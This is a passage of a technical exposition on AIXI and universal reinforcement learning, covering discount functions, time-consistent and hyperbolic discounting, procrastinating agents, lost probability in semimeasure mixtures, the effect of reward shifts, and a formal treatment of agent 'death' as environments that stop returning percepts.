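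His example of this failure involves holidays. An agent that has worked for √l days in a row may take the next l days off. A day of work gives a reward of 0 and a day off gives 1. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for 100 days and then take 10,000 off. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first, so the immortal agent works forever and is never rewarded. If it instead alternated two days of work with four days off, it would average a reward of 2/3 per day.

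Maximising the long-run average reward per cycle avoids infinite totals, but the rewards from any finite stretch of time don't affect that average. An agent could waste its first billion cycles without lowering its average, provided it can still recover. In some environments the average also doesn't converge.

Discounting gives the button environment a best policy, though the reward from that policy can be modest. With γ = 0.99, waiting another cycle is better only while t is below 10, and pressing in cycle 10 or cycle 11 is equally good. With weights 1/(t(t+1)), the agent presses in cycle 2 and receives a reward of 0.5.

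### Why finite total weight is enough

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy exists in every environment if the sets of actions and observations are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights have a finite sum.

The first is continuity, which means that policies that agree for a long time have nearly equal values. If two policies choose the same actions after every history up to cycle t, only the rewards after cycle t can differ. Those rewards contribute at most Γ_{t+1} to the weighted sum, and Γ_{t+1} shrinks to zero as t grows.

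The second is compactness, which means that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. Some sequence of deterministic policies has values that approach the upper limit V*. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. There are also finitely many ways to respond to the first percept, so infinitely many of the policies that share this first action also respond alike. Repeating this selection for every later cycle gives a set of shared choices that defines a policy π.

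For any cycle t, the original sequence contains policies that agree with π up to t and whose values are arbitrarily close to V*. By continuity, the value of π is within Γ_{t+1} of theirs. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the value of π is exactly V*, so π is a best policy. This proof of existence gives no way to compute such a policy.

It also explains why the button example has no best policy. The policies "press in cycle 2", "press in cycle 3" and so on converge to "never press", because each agrees with it for longer than the last. Without discounting, their values rise towards 1 while the value of their limit is 0, so the value function is not continuous. With summable weights, a very late press adds almost nothing to a policy's value, so the values converge to 0, as continuity requires.

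The proof applies to AIXI's mixture ξ as well as to a known environment, since it doesn't require the percept probabilities to sum to 1. All the discount functions in the table except the last have a finite sum.

### Environments with a bounded total reward

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed dropping the discount function and restricting the environments instead. Every cycle has weight 1, but an environment qualifies only if its total reward can never exceed a fixed bound. Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant because the environment can encode a preference for early or late rewards and the risk of waiting. For example, one environment might give less reward for each successive game of chess, while another might give the same reward for each of a hundred games and then none.

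The restriction excludes some ordinary environments. The vending machine from the first section gives a reward of 1 for every bar, so its total reward has no bound. To meet the restriction, it would have to give less and less reward per bar or eventually run out. The designer also loses a direct way to adjust how far-sighted the agent is.

A bounded total reward gives every policy a finite value but doesn't guarantee a best policy, as the button environment shows. For weights without a finite sum, Lattimore and Hutter therefore require instead that the expected reward still to come shrink to zero under each policy. As stated, this condition is too weak for their existence theorem, because the button environment meets it. If a policy presses the button in cycle t, the expected reward after that cycle is zero, and if it never presses, the expected reward is zero throughout.

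The continuity step requires that, for every ε > 0, there is a single cycle after which no policy can expect more than ε in total further reward, whatever it has done before. The button environment violates this stronger requirement, since an agent that has waited until any given cycle can still expect nearly 1. Summable weights satisfy it, because every policy's expected reward from cycle t onward is at most Γ_t.

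### When the horizon makes no difference

In some environments, all sufficiently long horizons lead to the same action. Hutter calls an environment factorizable if its cycles divide into episodes whose probabilities multiply:

μ(all percepts || all actions) = μ_1(episode 1) · μ_2(episode 2) · μ_3(episode 3) · ...

Each factor depends only on the actions and percepts of its own episode. The agent's current action therefore can't affect later episodes, so their expected reward adds the same amount to the value of every current action and doesn't change which one is best. If no episode lasts longer than l cycles, any horizon of at least l cycles gives the same action, and letting m go to infinity doesn't change it.

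The boundaries between episodes must be fixed in advance. If a new game of chess begins as soon as the last one ends, a quick win leaves time for more games, and the horizon affects how much the agent values speed.

A more serious limitation is that the result is about AIμ, which already knows its environment. A mixture of factorizable environments is generally not factorizable, because what happens in one episode is evidence about the next. In the earlier two-lever example, each pull is an independent episode of length 1 in both candidate environments. An agent that knew which environment it was in would need to plan only one cycle ahead, but an agent that plans over the mixture tries lever B only if its lifetime is at least three cycles.

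Hutter conjectured that an infinite horizon is harmless for AIXI in a much wider range of environments, which he called weakly separable. Even if the selected action converges as the lifetime grows, it may still be a bad one, as in the button environment, where it converges to waiting.

### Discounted against average value

The average reward from cycle 1 to cycle m measures how well an agent has done so far, while the discounted value from cycle k onwards measures how well it will do from then on. Hutter's main theorem is that, for any sequence of rewards, the two have the same limit as m and k go to infinity, provided that both limits exist and the discount weights never increase.

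Whether the limits exist depends on how the horizon grows. Here Hutter uses the ratio Γ_k/γ_k, which he calls the quasi-horizon: the number of cycles the remaining weight would last if each cycle used up as much as the current one. For geometric weights it is 1/(1 - γ), and for weights 1/(k(k+1)) it is k + 1. For weights that never increase, he proves two results:

- If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to k, a limit for the average guarantees a limit for the discounted value.
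- If it grows at most in proportion to k, a limit for the discounted value guarantees a limit for the average.

Power weights satisfy both conditions, so with them either limit exists exactly when the other does.

The proof of the first result rewrites the discounted value as a combination of averages. Suppose that from some cycle on, the average always stays within ε of its limit, here called u. Then, for later k, the discounted value satisfies

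|V_k - u| < (1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k) · ε

For weights 1/(k(k+1)), the factor in front of ε never exceeds 3, so the discounted value also converges to u. For geometric weights with γ = 0.99, the factor is 201 at cycle 10,000 and keeps growing, so the bound does not guarantee convergence.

The following examples use rewards of 0 and 1. In the second and third rows, the rewards are one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. In the last row, the runs double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

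| Rewards | Weights | Average reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Tends to 1/2 | Alternates between 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Runs growing by one | Geometric | Tends to 1/2 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 |
| Runs growing by one | 1/(t(t+1)) | Tends to 1/2 | Tends to 1/2 |
| Runs that double | 1/(t ln² t) | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Tends to 1/2 |

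At the start of a long run of 1s or 0s, a geometric agent gives almost no weight to rewards after the run, so its value is close to 1 for a run of 1s and close to 0 for a run of 0s. An agent whose horizon grows with its age takes more and more runs into account, so their differences average out.

The limits of the average reward and the discounted value can both exist but differ if the weights are allowed to rise. Let the rewards be 1 in odd cycles and 0 in even cycles, and give the odd cycles no weight. The average tends to 1/2, while the discounted value is always 0. Smoother weights can have the same effect. Hutter constructs weights that oscillate ever more slowly as they decline, and with them the reward sequence whose runs grow by one has a discounted value of 1/2 - 1/π, or about 0.18. Universal weights also rise and fall, since a large round number can be simpler than the numbers before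 it, so the equality theorem doesn't cover this discount function, which Hutter had favoured in 2003.

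## Time consistency

In the previous section, each cycle had a single weight γ_t, which the agent used for its whole life. If an agent instead weighs the same future reward differently at different ages, it may make a plan in one cycle and abandon it in the next, even though everything has gone as it expected.

### The discount matrix

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, collect an agent's weights in a discount matrix. The entry d_k(t) is the weight that the agent, when it plans in cycle k, gives to the reward in cycle t. In cycle k it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

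d_k(k) · r_k + d_k(k+1) · r_{k+1} + d_k(k+2) · r_{k+2} + ...

The table shows part of the matrix for two agents. For one, the weight depends on the cycle in which the reward arrives, so d_k(t) = 1/t². For the other, it depends on the delay, so d_k(t) = 1/(1 + t - k)².

| Weights | Planning in cycle | Reward in cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cycle | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/16 |
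| By cycle | 2 | | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/16 |
| By cycle | 3 | | | 1/9 | 1/16 |
| By delay | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/16 |
| By delay | 2 | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| By delay | 3 | | | 1 | 1/4 |

The two agents have identical weights in cycle 1. After that, one agent keeps using the rest of its first row, while the other restarts the row every cycle.

A discount matrix is time consistent if, in every environment, a policy that is best under one cycle's weights stays best under every later cycle's weights over the remaining time. An agent that reacts to a surprising percept isn't being inconsistent, because its policy already includes a response to every possible percept.

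### When plans stay the same

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a matrix is time consistent exactly when, for each cycle k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) for every t ≥ k

In other words, each later list of weights must be a rescaled copy of what is left of the first list.

One direction of the proof takes a line. If all the remaining weights change by the same factor α_k, the value of every policy from cycle k onwards changes by that factor too, so the best policy stays the best. (The division by Γ_t in the previous section is a rescaling of this kind.)

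For the other direction, suppose the weights of cycle k are not a rescaled copy. If one list gives some cycle t a positive weight and the other gives it zero, consider a choice between a reward of 1 in cycle t and no reward. The reward is strictly better under the first list, but the two options tie under the second, so the sets of best policies differ.

Otherwise there must be two cycles, t_1 and t_2, whose relative weights have changed:

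d_1(t_2) / d_1(t_1) ≠ d_k(t_2) / d_k(t_1)

Now offer the agent a choice between a reward of r in cycle t_1 and a reward of 1 in cycle t_2. It prefers the reward in t_1 whenever r is greater than the ratio of the two weights. If r lies halfway between the two ratios, the agent prefers one option in cycle 1 and the other in cycle k. (If r comes out above 1, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the allowed range.)

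The delay-based agent in the table gives cycle 4 9/16 of the weight of cycle 3 when it plans in cycle 1, but only 1/4 when it plans in cycle 3. Suppose it can receive a reward of either 0.4 in cycle 3 or 1 in cycle 4. In cycle 1 it plans to wait, because 1/16 is more than 0.4/9. In cycle 3 it takes the 0.4, because the later reward is now worth only 0.25. For the other agent the ratio is 9/16 in both cycles, so it waits as planned.

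### Strotz's result and hyperbolic discounting

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied agents whose weights depend only on delay, so that d_k(t) = f(t - k) for some function f. He worked in continuous time and showed that only exponential (geometric) weights keep such an agent consistent. In discrete time this follows from the theorem. Setting k = 2 gives

f(t - 2) = α_2 · f(t - 1) for every t ≥ 2

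so f(0) = α_2 · f(1), f(1) = α_2 · f(2), and so on. Each extra cycle of delay divides the weight by the same number α_2. The weights are therefore geometric, with γ = 1/α_2.

The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of n cycles has weight 1/(1 + κn). A larger κ makes the agent more impatient. Economists use this form because it fits people's stated preferences. Many people prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years.

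With κ = 1 per week, $50 in three weeks is worth $50/4 = $12.50 now, less than the $20. When both rewards are moved three years further away, the $50 is worth about $0.31 and the $20 about $0.13, so the preference reverses. A geometric discounter cannot reverse its preference this way, because three extra weeks always multiply the value by the same factor.

### Why power weights are consistent too

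Papers on reinforcement learning often state Strotz's result without its condition. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, write that exponential discounting is the only temporally consistent form, and cite Lattimore and Hutter as one source for the proof. The claim is correct for the discount functions they define, which take only the delay as input. The power weights of the previous section fall outside that class because they depend on the agent's age. They are still consistent, because every row of their matrix repeats the first.

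Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity: judged from a single date, the ranking of two rewards stays the same if both move by the same amount of time.
- Time invariance: the agent's preferences depend only on how far away rewards are, and not on the date.
- Time consistency: the ranking of two rewards on fixed dates doesn't change as those dates approach.

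Any two of these properties imply the third. For instance, suppose an agent is time invariant and consistent. By invariance, its ranking of two rewards stays the same when the rewards and the date of judgement all move forward by the same amount. By consistency, the ranking also stays the same when the date of judgement then moves back to where it started. Only the rewards have moved overall, so the agent is stationary.

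| Weights | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, fixed γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power, by age | No | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, by delay | No | Yes | No |
| Geometric, with γ changing with age | Yes | No | No |

Strotz's condition amounts to time invariance. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, make the same point about groups, whose joint preferences can be time-consistent if they don't have to be time-invariant.

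Giving it up makes the agent more patient as it ages. With weights 1/t², a reward ten cycles away counts for 1/4 as much as an immediate one when the agent is in cycle 10, and for 98% as much when it is in cycle 1,000. But this never overturns a plan, because the agent in cycle 10 already compared rewards in cycles 1,000 and 1,010 at the same 98%. (Not every result carries over to these weights. Kim and Lee extend their guarantees for AIQI to other time-consistent weights, but only to those that fall faster than geometric ones.)

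Halevy also tested whether reversals like the one between $20 and $50 show time inconsistency. Students chose between a payment now and a slightly different one a week later, and then between the same payments, each delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again. More than half of the 117 students in the main analysis were time consistent, meaning that they stuck to their earlier answer. About a quarter of those were not stationary, meaning that their two answers on the first day differed. About half of the inconsistent students were stationary. So a reversal between two answers given on the same day is poor evidence that someone will abandon a plan. The agent with weights 1/t² would also show this kind of reversal.

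A hyperbolic discount curve can have a consistent interpretation. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) treats the weight S(t) as the probability that a task is still running at time t. If the task has a constant risk of ending, but the agent doesn't know how large the risk is, S(t) can be hyperbolic. The agent's estimate of the risk falls the longer the task lasts. With one such prior, the expected risk per unit of time is 2/(10 + t), which is 0.2 at the start and 0.1 if the task is still running after 10 units.

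At time t, the correct weight for a reward at a later time τ is then S(τ)/S(t), the probability of reaching τ given that the task has reached t. These are the original weights rescaled, so the agent is consistent. It would become inconsistent if it reset the weights to S(τ - t) at every step, forgetting what it had learned about the risk.

### An agent that delays for ever

Time inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any step. Stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t+1), which is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, while continuing gives 0.

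Suppose the agent counts only the rewards of the current cycle and the next one, both with weight 1. At step 1 it can take a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it moves on, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 it can take 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it moves on again. The next reward is always larger and falls within the two cycles the agent counts, so the agent never stops and therefore earns nothing.

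A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 compares γ^t · t/(t+1) across steps. The values for the first four steps are 0.45, 0.54, 0.547 and 0.525, and they keep falling after that, so the agent plans to stop at step 3. When it reaches step 3, stopping gives 0.75 and waiting one more step would give 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, so it stops as planned.

The two-step agent has a good plan in every cycle but discards it in the next, whereas the immortal agent of the previous section had no best policy to follow.

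Looking further ahead doesn't help if all the weights are equal. An agent that counts the next thousand cycles plans to stop in the last of them, but that last cycle moves one later with every cycle that passes, so the agent never stops. Only a fixed final cycle, such as the lifetime m in Hutter's original definition, removes the problem.

Lattimore and Hutter note that many programs nevertheless look a constant number of steps ahead, including those that play games with a fixed search depth. They suggest that this rarely causes serious trouble because few strategic games have rewards like those in the example.

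### How much a small inconsistency can cost

Rounding errors and limited search depth make almost every real program slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter bound the damage. Let Δ_k measure how far the weights shift between cycle k and the next:

Δ_k = Σ_{i > k} |d_k(i) - d_{k+1}(i)|

Take an agent that, in every cycle, follows the best plan by that cycle's weights. Judged by the weights of cycle 1, its expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

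ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + ... + Δ_{t-1}

where t is the first cycle from which no policy can expect more than ε in further value, again by the weights of cycle 1. The shifts add up in this way because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one list of weights with the next therefore changes the difference in value between two policies by at most Δ_k.

Suppose an agent has geometric weights 0.9^t but can only look 50 cycles ahead. In each cycle, its search includes one new reward, whose weight is Δ_k. The loss is then less than 0.05, compared with a total weight of 9 over all cycles. The errors do not compound, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the search gets deeper.

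For the two-step agent, the newly visible reward has weight 1, so each Δ_k is 1. The bound is then 2, which is trivial because the agent counts only two rewards of at most 1 each. Lattimore and Hutter also construct cases in which the loss comes close to the bound, so no better bound of this form is possible.

### Future selves as players in a game

An agent may know that its weights are going to change. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of acting on this, using the example of a person who discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1. Buying a gym membership gives a reward of -1, exercising in the next step gives -16, and enjoying the benefits in the step after that gives 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode.

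At the start, buying and exercising is worth -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. But once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, so going home looks better.

| Policy | Behaviour | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to the original plan | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive: makes a new plan at each step and expects to follow it | Buys, then goes home | -1 |
| Sophisticated: predicts its later choices | Goes home without buying | 0 |

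An agent that reruns expectimax in each cycle with that cycle's weights is naive, because it plans as if its current weights will also govern its later choices. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as a result of bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. A naive gym member makes this mistake by buying a membership, expecting to use it, and then not going.

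To follow a resolute policy, an agent needs some way to bind its later selves to it. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing they will have different preferences in the evening. A programmer can make the agent keep its first list of discount weights, which turns any discount matrix into a consistent one.

The sophisticated approach treats the agent's successive selves as players in a game, an idea that *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) traces to Strotz. Player k chooses only the action in cycle k and values the resulting rewards by the weights d_k. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after any history, no player can do better by changing its own action while the others follow the policy.

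Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists under the previous section's conditions for a best policy, as long as every list of weights has a finite sum. They first set all rewards after some cycle n to zero. The game then has a last relevant move, and working backwards from it gives an equilibrium. Increasing n gives a sequence of these policies, which has a convergent subsequence by the compactness argument from the previous section. Rewards in the distant future have almost no effect on any player's value, so the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

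In the stopping example, the two-step agent has exactly two equilibria among deterministic policies. The current player should stop if the next one will move on, and move on if the next one will stop, so the players alternate. Either they stop at odd steps, and the agent gets 1/2 at step 1, or they stop at even steps, and it gets 2/3 at step 2. Both are better than delaying forever.

The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the agent should follow. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player should choose the even steps, since 2/3 is more than 1/2. But if every player could choose again, the player at step 2 would switch to the odd steps to get 3/4 at step 3, and the endless delay would return. The choice therefore has to bind the later players, but the game was meant to work without such commitments. Lattimore and Hutter leave the question open and consider it another reason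 to use consistent weights.

Equilibria can also be hard to compute. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study agents whose discount factor γ changes with age. One such agent plans with γ = 0.95 to wait for a reward of 110 in step 4 instead of taking 100 in step 3. A step later its γ has dropped to 0.75, and it prefers the 100. Gan and colleagues give a method for constructing an equilibrium when the factors converge, apart from certain exceptional values. But they prove that deciding whether any equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time. With a constant γ, an optimal policy can be found in polynomial time.

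Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that an MDP with finitely many states may have no deterministic equilibrium of the usual kind, in which actions depend only on the current state. (Lattimore and Hutter's policies can use the whole history, including the cycle number.) Cao and Wang therefore allow randomised policies and add a small bonus for randomness. Their algorithm repeatedly improves the policy against its own future behaviour. It converges quickly when the agent discounts strongly, but in a two-state example with weak discounting it can alternate between two policies forever.

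### Experiments with a known environment

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount functions in simulation. The simulations used AIμ, which knows its environment, so that mistakes in learning could not affect the results. The agent planned with ρUCT, the sampling method described earlier.

In each cycle, the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required choosing the second option for six cycles in a row. Taking the 4 reset its progress. Over 200 cycles, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always working towards the large one earned 33,000. The experimenters compared each action with the plan from the previous cycle to detect inconsistency.

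- **Geometric weights:** the agent took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less and the large ones when it was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched erratically between them. It never acted inconsistently by the experimenters' test.
- **Hyperbolic weights:** Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1 to 3. The agent collected the large rewards when κ was below 1.8 and the small ones from 1.8 upwards. At exactly 1.8, it planned in every cycle to take one more small reward and then start on the large one. It never started, so all 200 of its actions were inconsistent.
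- **Power weights, with exponent 1.01:** the agent took small rewards for about 100 cycles, then a mixture, and finally only large ones, for a total of 15,412. The test found no inconsistent actions.

The theory predicts procrastination of the kind seen at κ = 1.8, but not at that value with the stated weights. Starting on the large reward at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 · 5) = 100, while taking a reward of 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 1.8 · 6), or about 89. An exact planner with the same ten-cycle search would procrastinate only for κ above about 8.

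The power agent should also have gone for the large reward from the start, when doing so was worth about 164 and taking a 4 first was worth 144. The sampling planner is a likely reason it didn't, since six random choices in a row produce the large reward only once in 64 tries on average. The agent's gradual change of behaviour is therefore weak evidence for the effect of a growing horizon.

### General discounting combined with risk

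*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) combines general discount functions with attitudes to risk. Its agent uses the resolute approach, which means it fixes the discount curve at the start of an episode and follows a policy that depends on how much time has passed. The agent also tracks the reward it has accumulated, because a risk-averse agent may treat the same gamble differently depending on what it already has.

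Moghimi and colleagues had an agent choose one of six targets at different distances in a small grid. Most of the targets were gambles with two equally likely payoffs. They combined three levels of risk aversion with two discount functions, and each of the six combinations led to a different target. With hyperbolic discounting, the risk-neutral agent chose the nearest target, which paid 40 or 0, and the most risk-averse agent chose the furthest, which paid 40 or 30.

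They also compared two agents with the same hyperbolic curve on 50 Atari video games. One kept the curve fixed to the start of the episode, while the other restarted it at every step, as an earlier method from 2019 does. The first agent, which is time-consistent, did better in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 40% and a median of 18%. It still did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that could see how much time had passed, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result. Each comparison used three training runs of 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length.

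## Environments that stop, and the range of rewards

An agent's rewards can end at a chosen horizon or shrink under a discount function. In AIXI's mixture ξ, they can also end early, because some programs produce a few percepts and then stop. The agent then needs a value for a future with no percepts, and that value depends on where zero lies on the reward scale.

### Programs that fall silent

In the earlier two-button example, two programs were still consistent with the history after the agent pressed A and received a reward of 1: q_1 (weight 1/8), which always rewards A, and q_3 (weight 1/32), which rewards B from the second cycle on. Suppose we add a program q_4 that rewards A in the first cycle and then enters an endless loop. It is four bits long, so its weight is 1/16.

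The remaining weight is then 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/16 = 7/32. In the second cycle, q_1 and q_3 will return a percept whichever button the agent presses, but q_4 never will. The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible percepts therefore sum to only 5/7, and the missing 2/7 is the lost probability. For any environment ν,

L_ν(h a) = 1 - Σ_e ν(e | h a)

An environment that loses probability after some history is a semimeasure but not a probability distribution. In the example, the loss is the same for both buttons, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. With one cycle left, A has an expected reward of 4/7 and B has 1/7. The loss matters when it depends on what the agent does.

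Programs like q_4 can't all be removed from the mixture, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever produce another percept. A program that has output nothing for a billion steps may still be computing its next one. Wyeth and Hutter likewise say that nobody can filter out the hypotheses that lose probability.

We can still define a mixture over only the programs that produce output forever, even though we cannot list them. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) studies this mixture for sequences without actions. For some universal machines, no program can compute the mixture's probabilities even in the limit, whereas a program can approximate the ordinary mixture from below.

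Another option is to write the hypotheses in a language whose programs always finish. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, does this with languages such as typed lambda calculi. These languages can simulate any Turing machine that has a time limit, and a program can then calculate the value of every action to any desired precision. However, no such language can express every computable environment, by the diagonal argument from the section on the universal mixture.

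### Two formulas for value

Two ways of writing the value of a policy, which agree under proper probabilities, give different answers when percepts can stop. With a lifetime of m cycles, the recursive value is

V^π_ν(h_{<t}) = Σ_{k=t}^{m} Σ_{e_{t:k}} r_k · ν(e_{t:k} | h_{<t} a_{t:k})

and the iterative value is

W^π_ν(h_{<t}) = Σ_{e_{t:m}} (r_t + ... + r_m) · ν(e_{t:m} | h_{<t} a_{t:m})

where π supplies the actions. The recursive formula multiplies each reward by the probability that the percepts continue up to that reward. The iterative formula multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability that the percepts continue all the way to cycle m. A history that stops earlier adds nothing to it, whatever the agent collected on the way.

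Suppose an agent lives for two cycles. Action A gives a reward of 1, and then nothing more arrives. Action B gives a reward of 0.4 in each cycle.

| First action | Rewards | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then no percept | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The recursive agent takes A and the iterative agent takes B. They can also disagree when A is not certain to stop the percepts. If A stops them with probability p and otherwise leads to a second reward of 0, its recursive value is still 1 but its iterative value is 1 - p, so the iterative agent takes B whenever p is above 0.2.

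The AIXI formula given earlier is the iterative one, because it counts only programs that produce all m percepts. Leike and Hutter trace this form to minimax search in games, where it causes no problems. For an agent with an unlimited lifetime, Hutter's 2005 book takes the limit of the iterative value as m grows, so only histories that continue forever count. Leike and Hutter prove that this can make the agent forgo almost all the available reward. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward ε followed by zeros forever. The iterative agent chooses the second action, however small ε is.

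They describe the iterative value as conditioning on survival, which is slightly imprecise because the formula multiplies by the chance of survival instead of dividing by it. With non-negative rewards, an iterative agent has more reason to avoid stopping than a recursive one, since stopping also cancels the rewards collected before it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the same point about its own two definitions of value, under one of which an agent that dies after two steps gets no credit for the rewards in those steps.

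The iterative formula can also make an agent abandon its plans, even with a fixed lifetime and equal weights on all rewards. Suppose there are two cycles, and the first gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent can take a sure reward of 0.4 or a gamble that gives 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives no percept.

| Planning in cycle | Formula | Sure reward | Gamble |
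|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iterative | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1/2 · (1 + 1) = 1 |
| 2 | Iterative | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Recursive | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 1.5 |
| 2 | Recursive | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In cycle 1, the iterative agent plans to take the sure reward, because losing the gamble would cancel the first reward as well. In cycle 2, the first reward is in the past and drops out of the sum, so the agent gambles. The recursive agent prefers the gamble in both cycles.

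Leike and Hutter use the recursive value mainly because it is easier to compute. With non-negative rewards, extending the recursive sum by a cycle never lowers it. The iterative sum can fall when the horizon moves further away, because more histories stop before reaching it. They show that, with an unlimited lifetime, for every universal machine some program computes a nearly optimal recursive AIXI in the limit, but for some universal machines no program does this for the iterative version. In the 2017 paper, they restated all their results in terms of the recursive value, which they called "arguably the correct one". The rest of this section uses the recursive value except where stated.

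### Why rewards have bounds

Hutter and Leike both assume that rewards are bounded. This assumption is needed only when there are infinitely many percepts. Each percept contains its reward, so a finite set of percepts already bounds the rewards.

Without a bound on rewards, discounting may no longer keep values finite. A reward of 2^t in cycle t cancels a discount weight of 2^(-t), so every cycle adds 1 to the total. A single gamble can also have an infinite expected reward. If it gives a reward of 2^n with probability 2^(-n), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected reward. A second gamble that always gives one unit more is clearly better, but its expected reward is infinite too, so an agent that compares expected rewards can't rank it higher.

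If rewards were unbounded, AIXI could not avoid gambles on huge but unlikely rewards, since its mixture would contain them from the start. A program of n bits can print numbers far larger than 2^n, so the rewards in some unlikely environments would more than make up for their small weights. Leike notes that even defining an optimal action is then no longer straightforward.

### Rescaling rewards under proper probabilities

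Leike's choice of 0 and 1 as the limits looks harmless, and under proper probabilities it is. Suppose every reward r becomes c · r + d, where c is positive. With a fixed lifetime m, the value of every policy from cycle t onwards becomes

c · V^π_ν(h_{<t}) + d · (m - t + 1)

The last term is the same for all policies, because they all receive m - t + 1 more rewards. With a fixed discount function and values divided by Γ_t, the last term is d. The ranking of the policies stays the same in both cases.

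In the vending machine example with two cycles left, pressing V twice was worth 21/16, and switching to C after a jam was worth 23/16. If a bar gives a reward of 5 instead of 1, and no bar gives 3 instead of 0, then c is 2 and d is 3. The values become 8.625 and 8.875, so switching to C is still better.

For an agent that plans over a mixture, the change has to apply to the rewards in every hypothesis. If someone changes only the rewards that the real machine sends, the agent receives different percepts, so different programs fit its history and its behaviour may change.

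### Why the zero point matters when percepts can stop

If percepts can stop, policies may differ in how many rewards they can expect to receive. The new value is then

c · V^π_ν(h_{<t}) + d · N

where N is the expected number of percepts still to come, up to the horizon. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is still harmless, but shifting them is not, because N can vary from policy to policy.

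Suppose that one option gives a reward of 0.4 and then ends, and another gives 0.3 twice. Now subtract 1 from every reward:

| Option | Original value | Value after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then no percept | 0.4 | -0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | -1.4 |

The longer option ranks higher before the shift and lower after it, because the unit is subtracted from its total reward twice. The ranking reverses when the amount subtracted exceeds 0.2.

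When an environment stops, each missing percept adds exactly 0 to the value, whatever scale the designer uses for the rewards. The agent therefore avoids stopping if its alternatives are worth more than 0 and prefers it if they are worth less.

### Lost probability as death

In 2015, Leike and Hutter mentioned that a finite percept sequence could mean either that the environment ends or that the agent dies. Martin, Everitt and Hutter developed the second interpretation into a theory in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They define death in cycle t as the environment returning no percept after the action a_t. A policy chooses its next action from a history that ends in a percept, so without one the agent can never act again. The probability of death is then the lost probability L_ν(h a).

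They also consider a more familiar model, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave. To convert between the models, they add a death percept that the environment returns with probability L_ν(h a) and then repeats forever. If this percept has reward 0, every policy keeps the same value, because the extra histories add only zeros to the sum. This equivalence depends on the recursive formula. Under the iterative formula, adding the death percept to the two-cycle example with A and B would raise A's value from 0 to 1.

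According to Martin and colleagues, the equivalence shows that an agent can plan around its own death without explicitly representing it. However, *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) points out that adding a death percept to AIXI's hypotheses changes the formal environment, so one must check again that the mixture has the properties its theorems need. The converted environment's probabilities sum to 1, so it lies outside AIXI's class unless it is computable.

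Martin and colleagues then derive how AIμ, which knows its environment, treats an action that is certain to bring no further percept:

- If all rewards are non-negative and some other action has a positive value, AIμ never takes the fatal action.
- If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because 0 is more than any sum of negative numbers.

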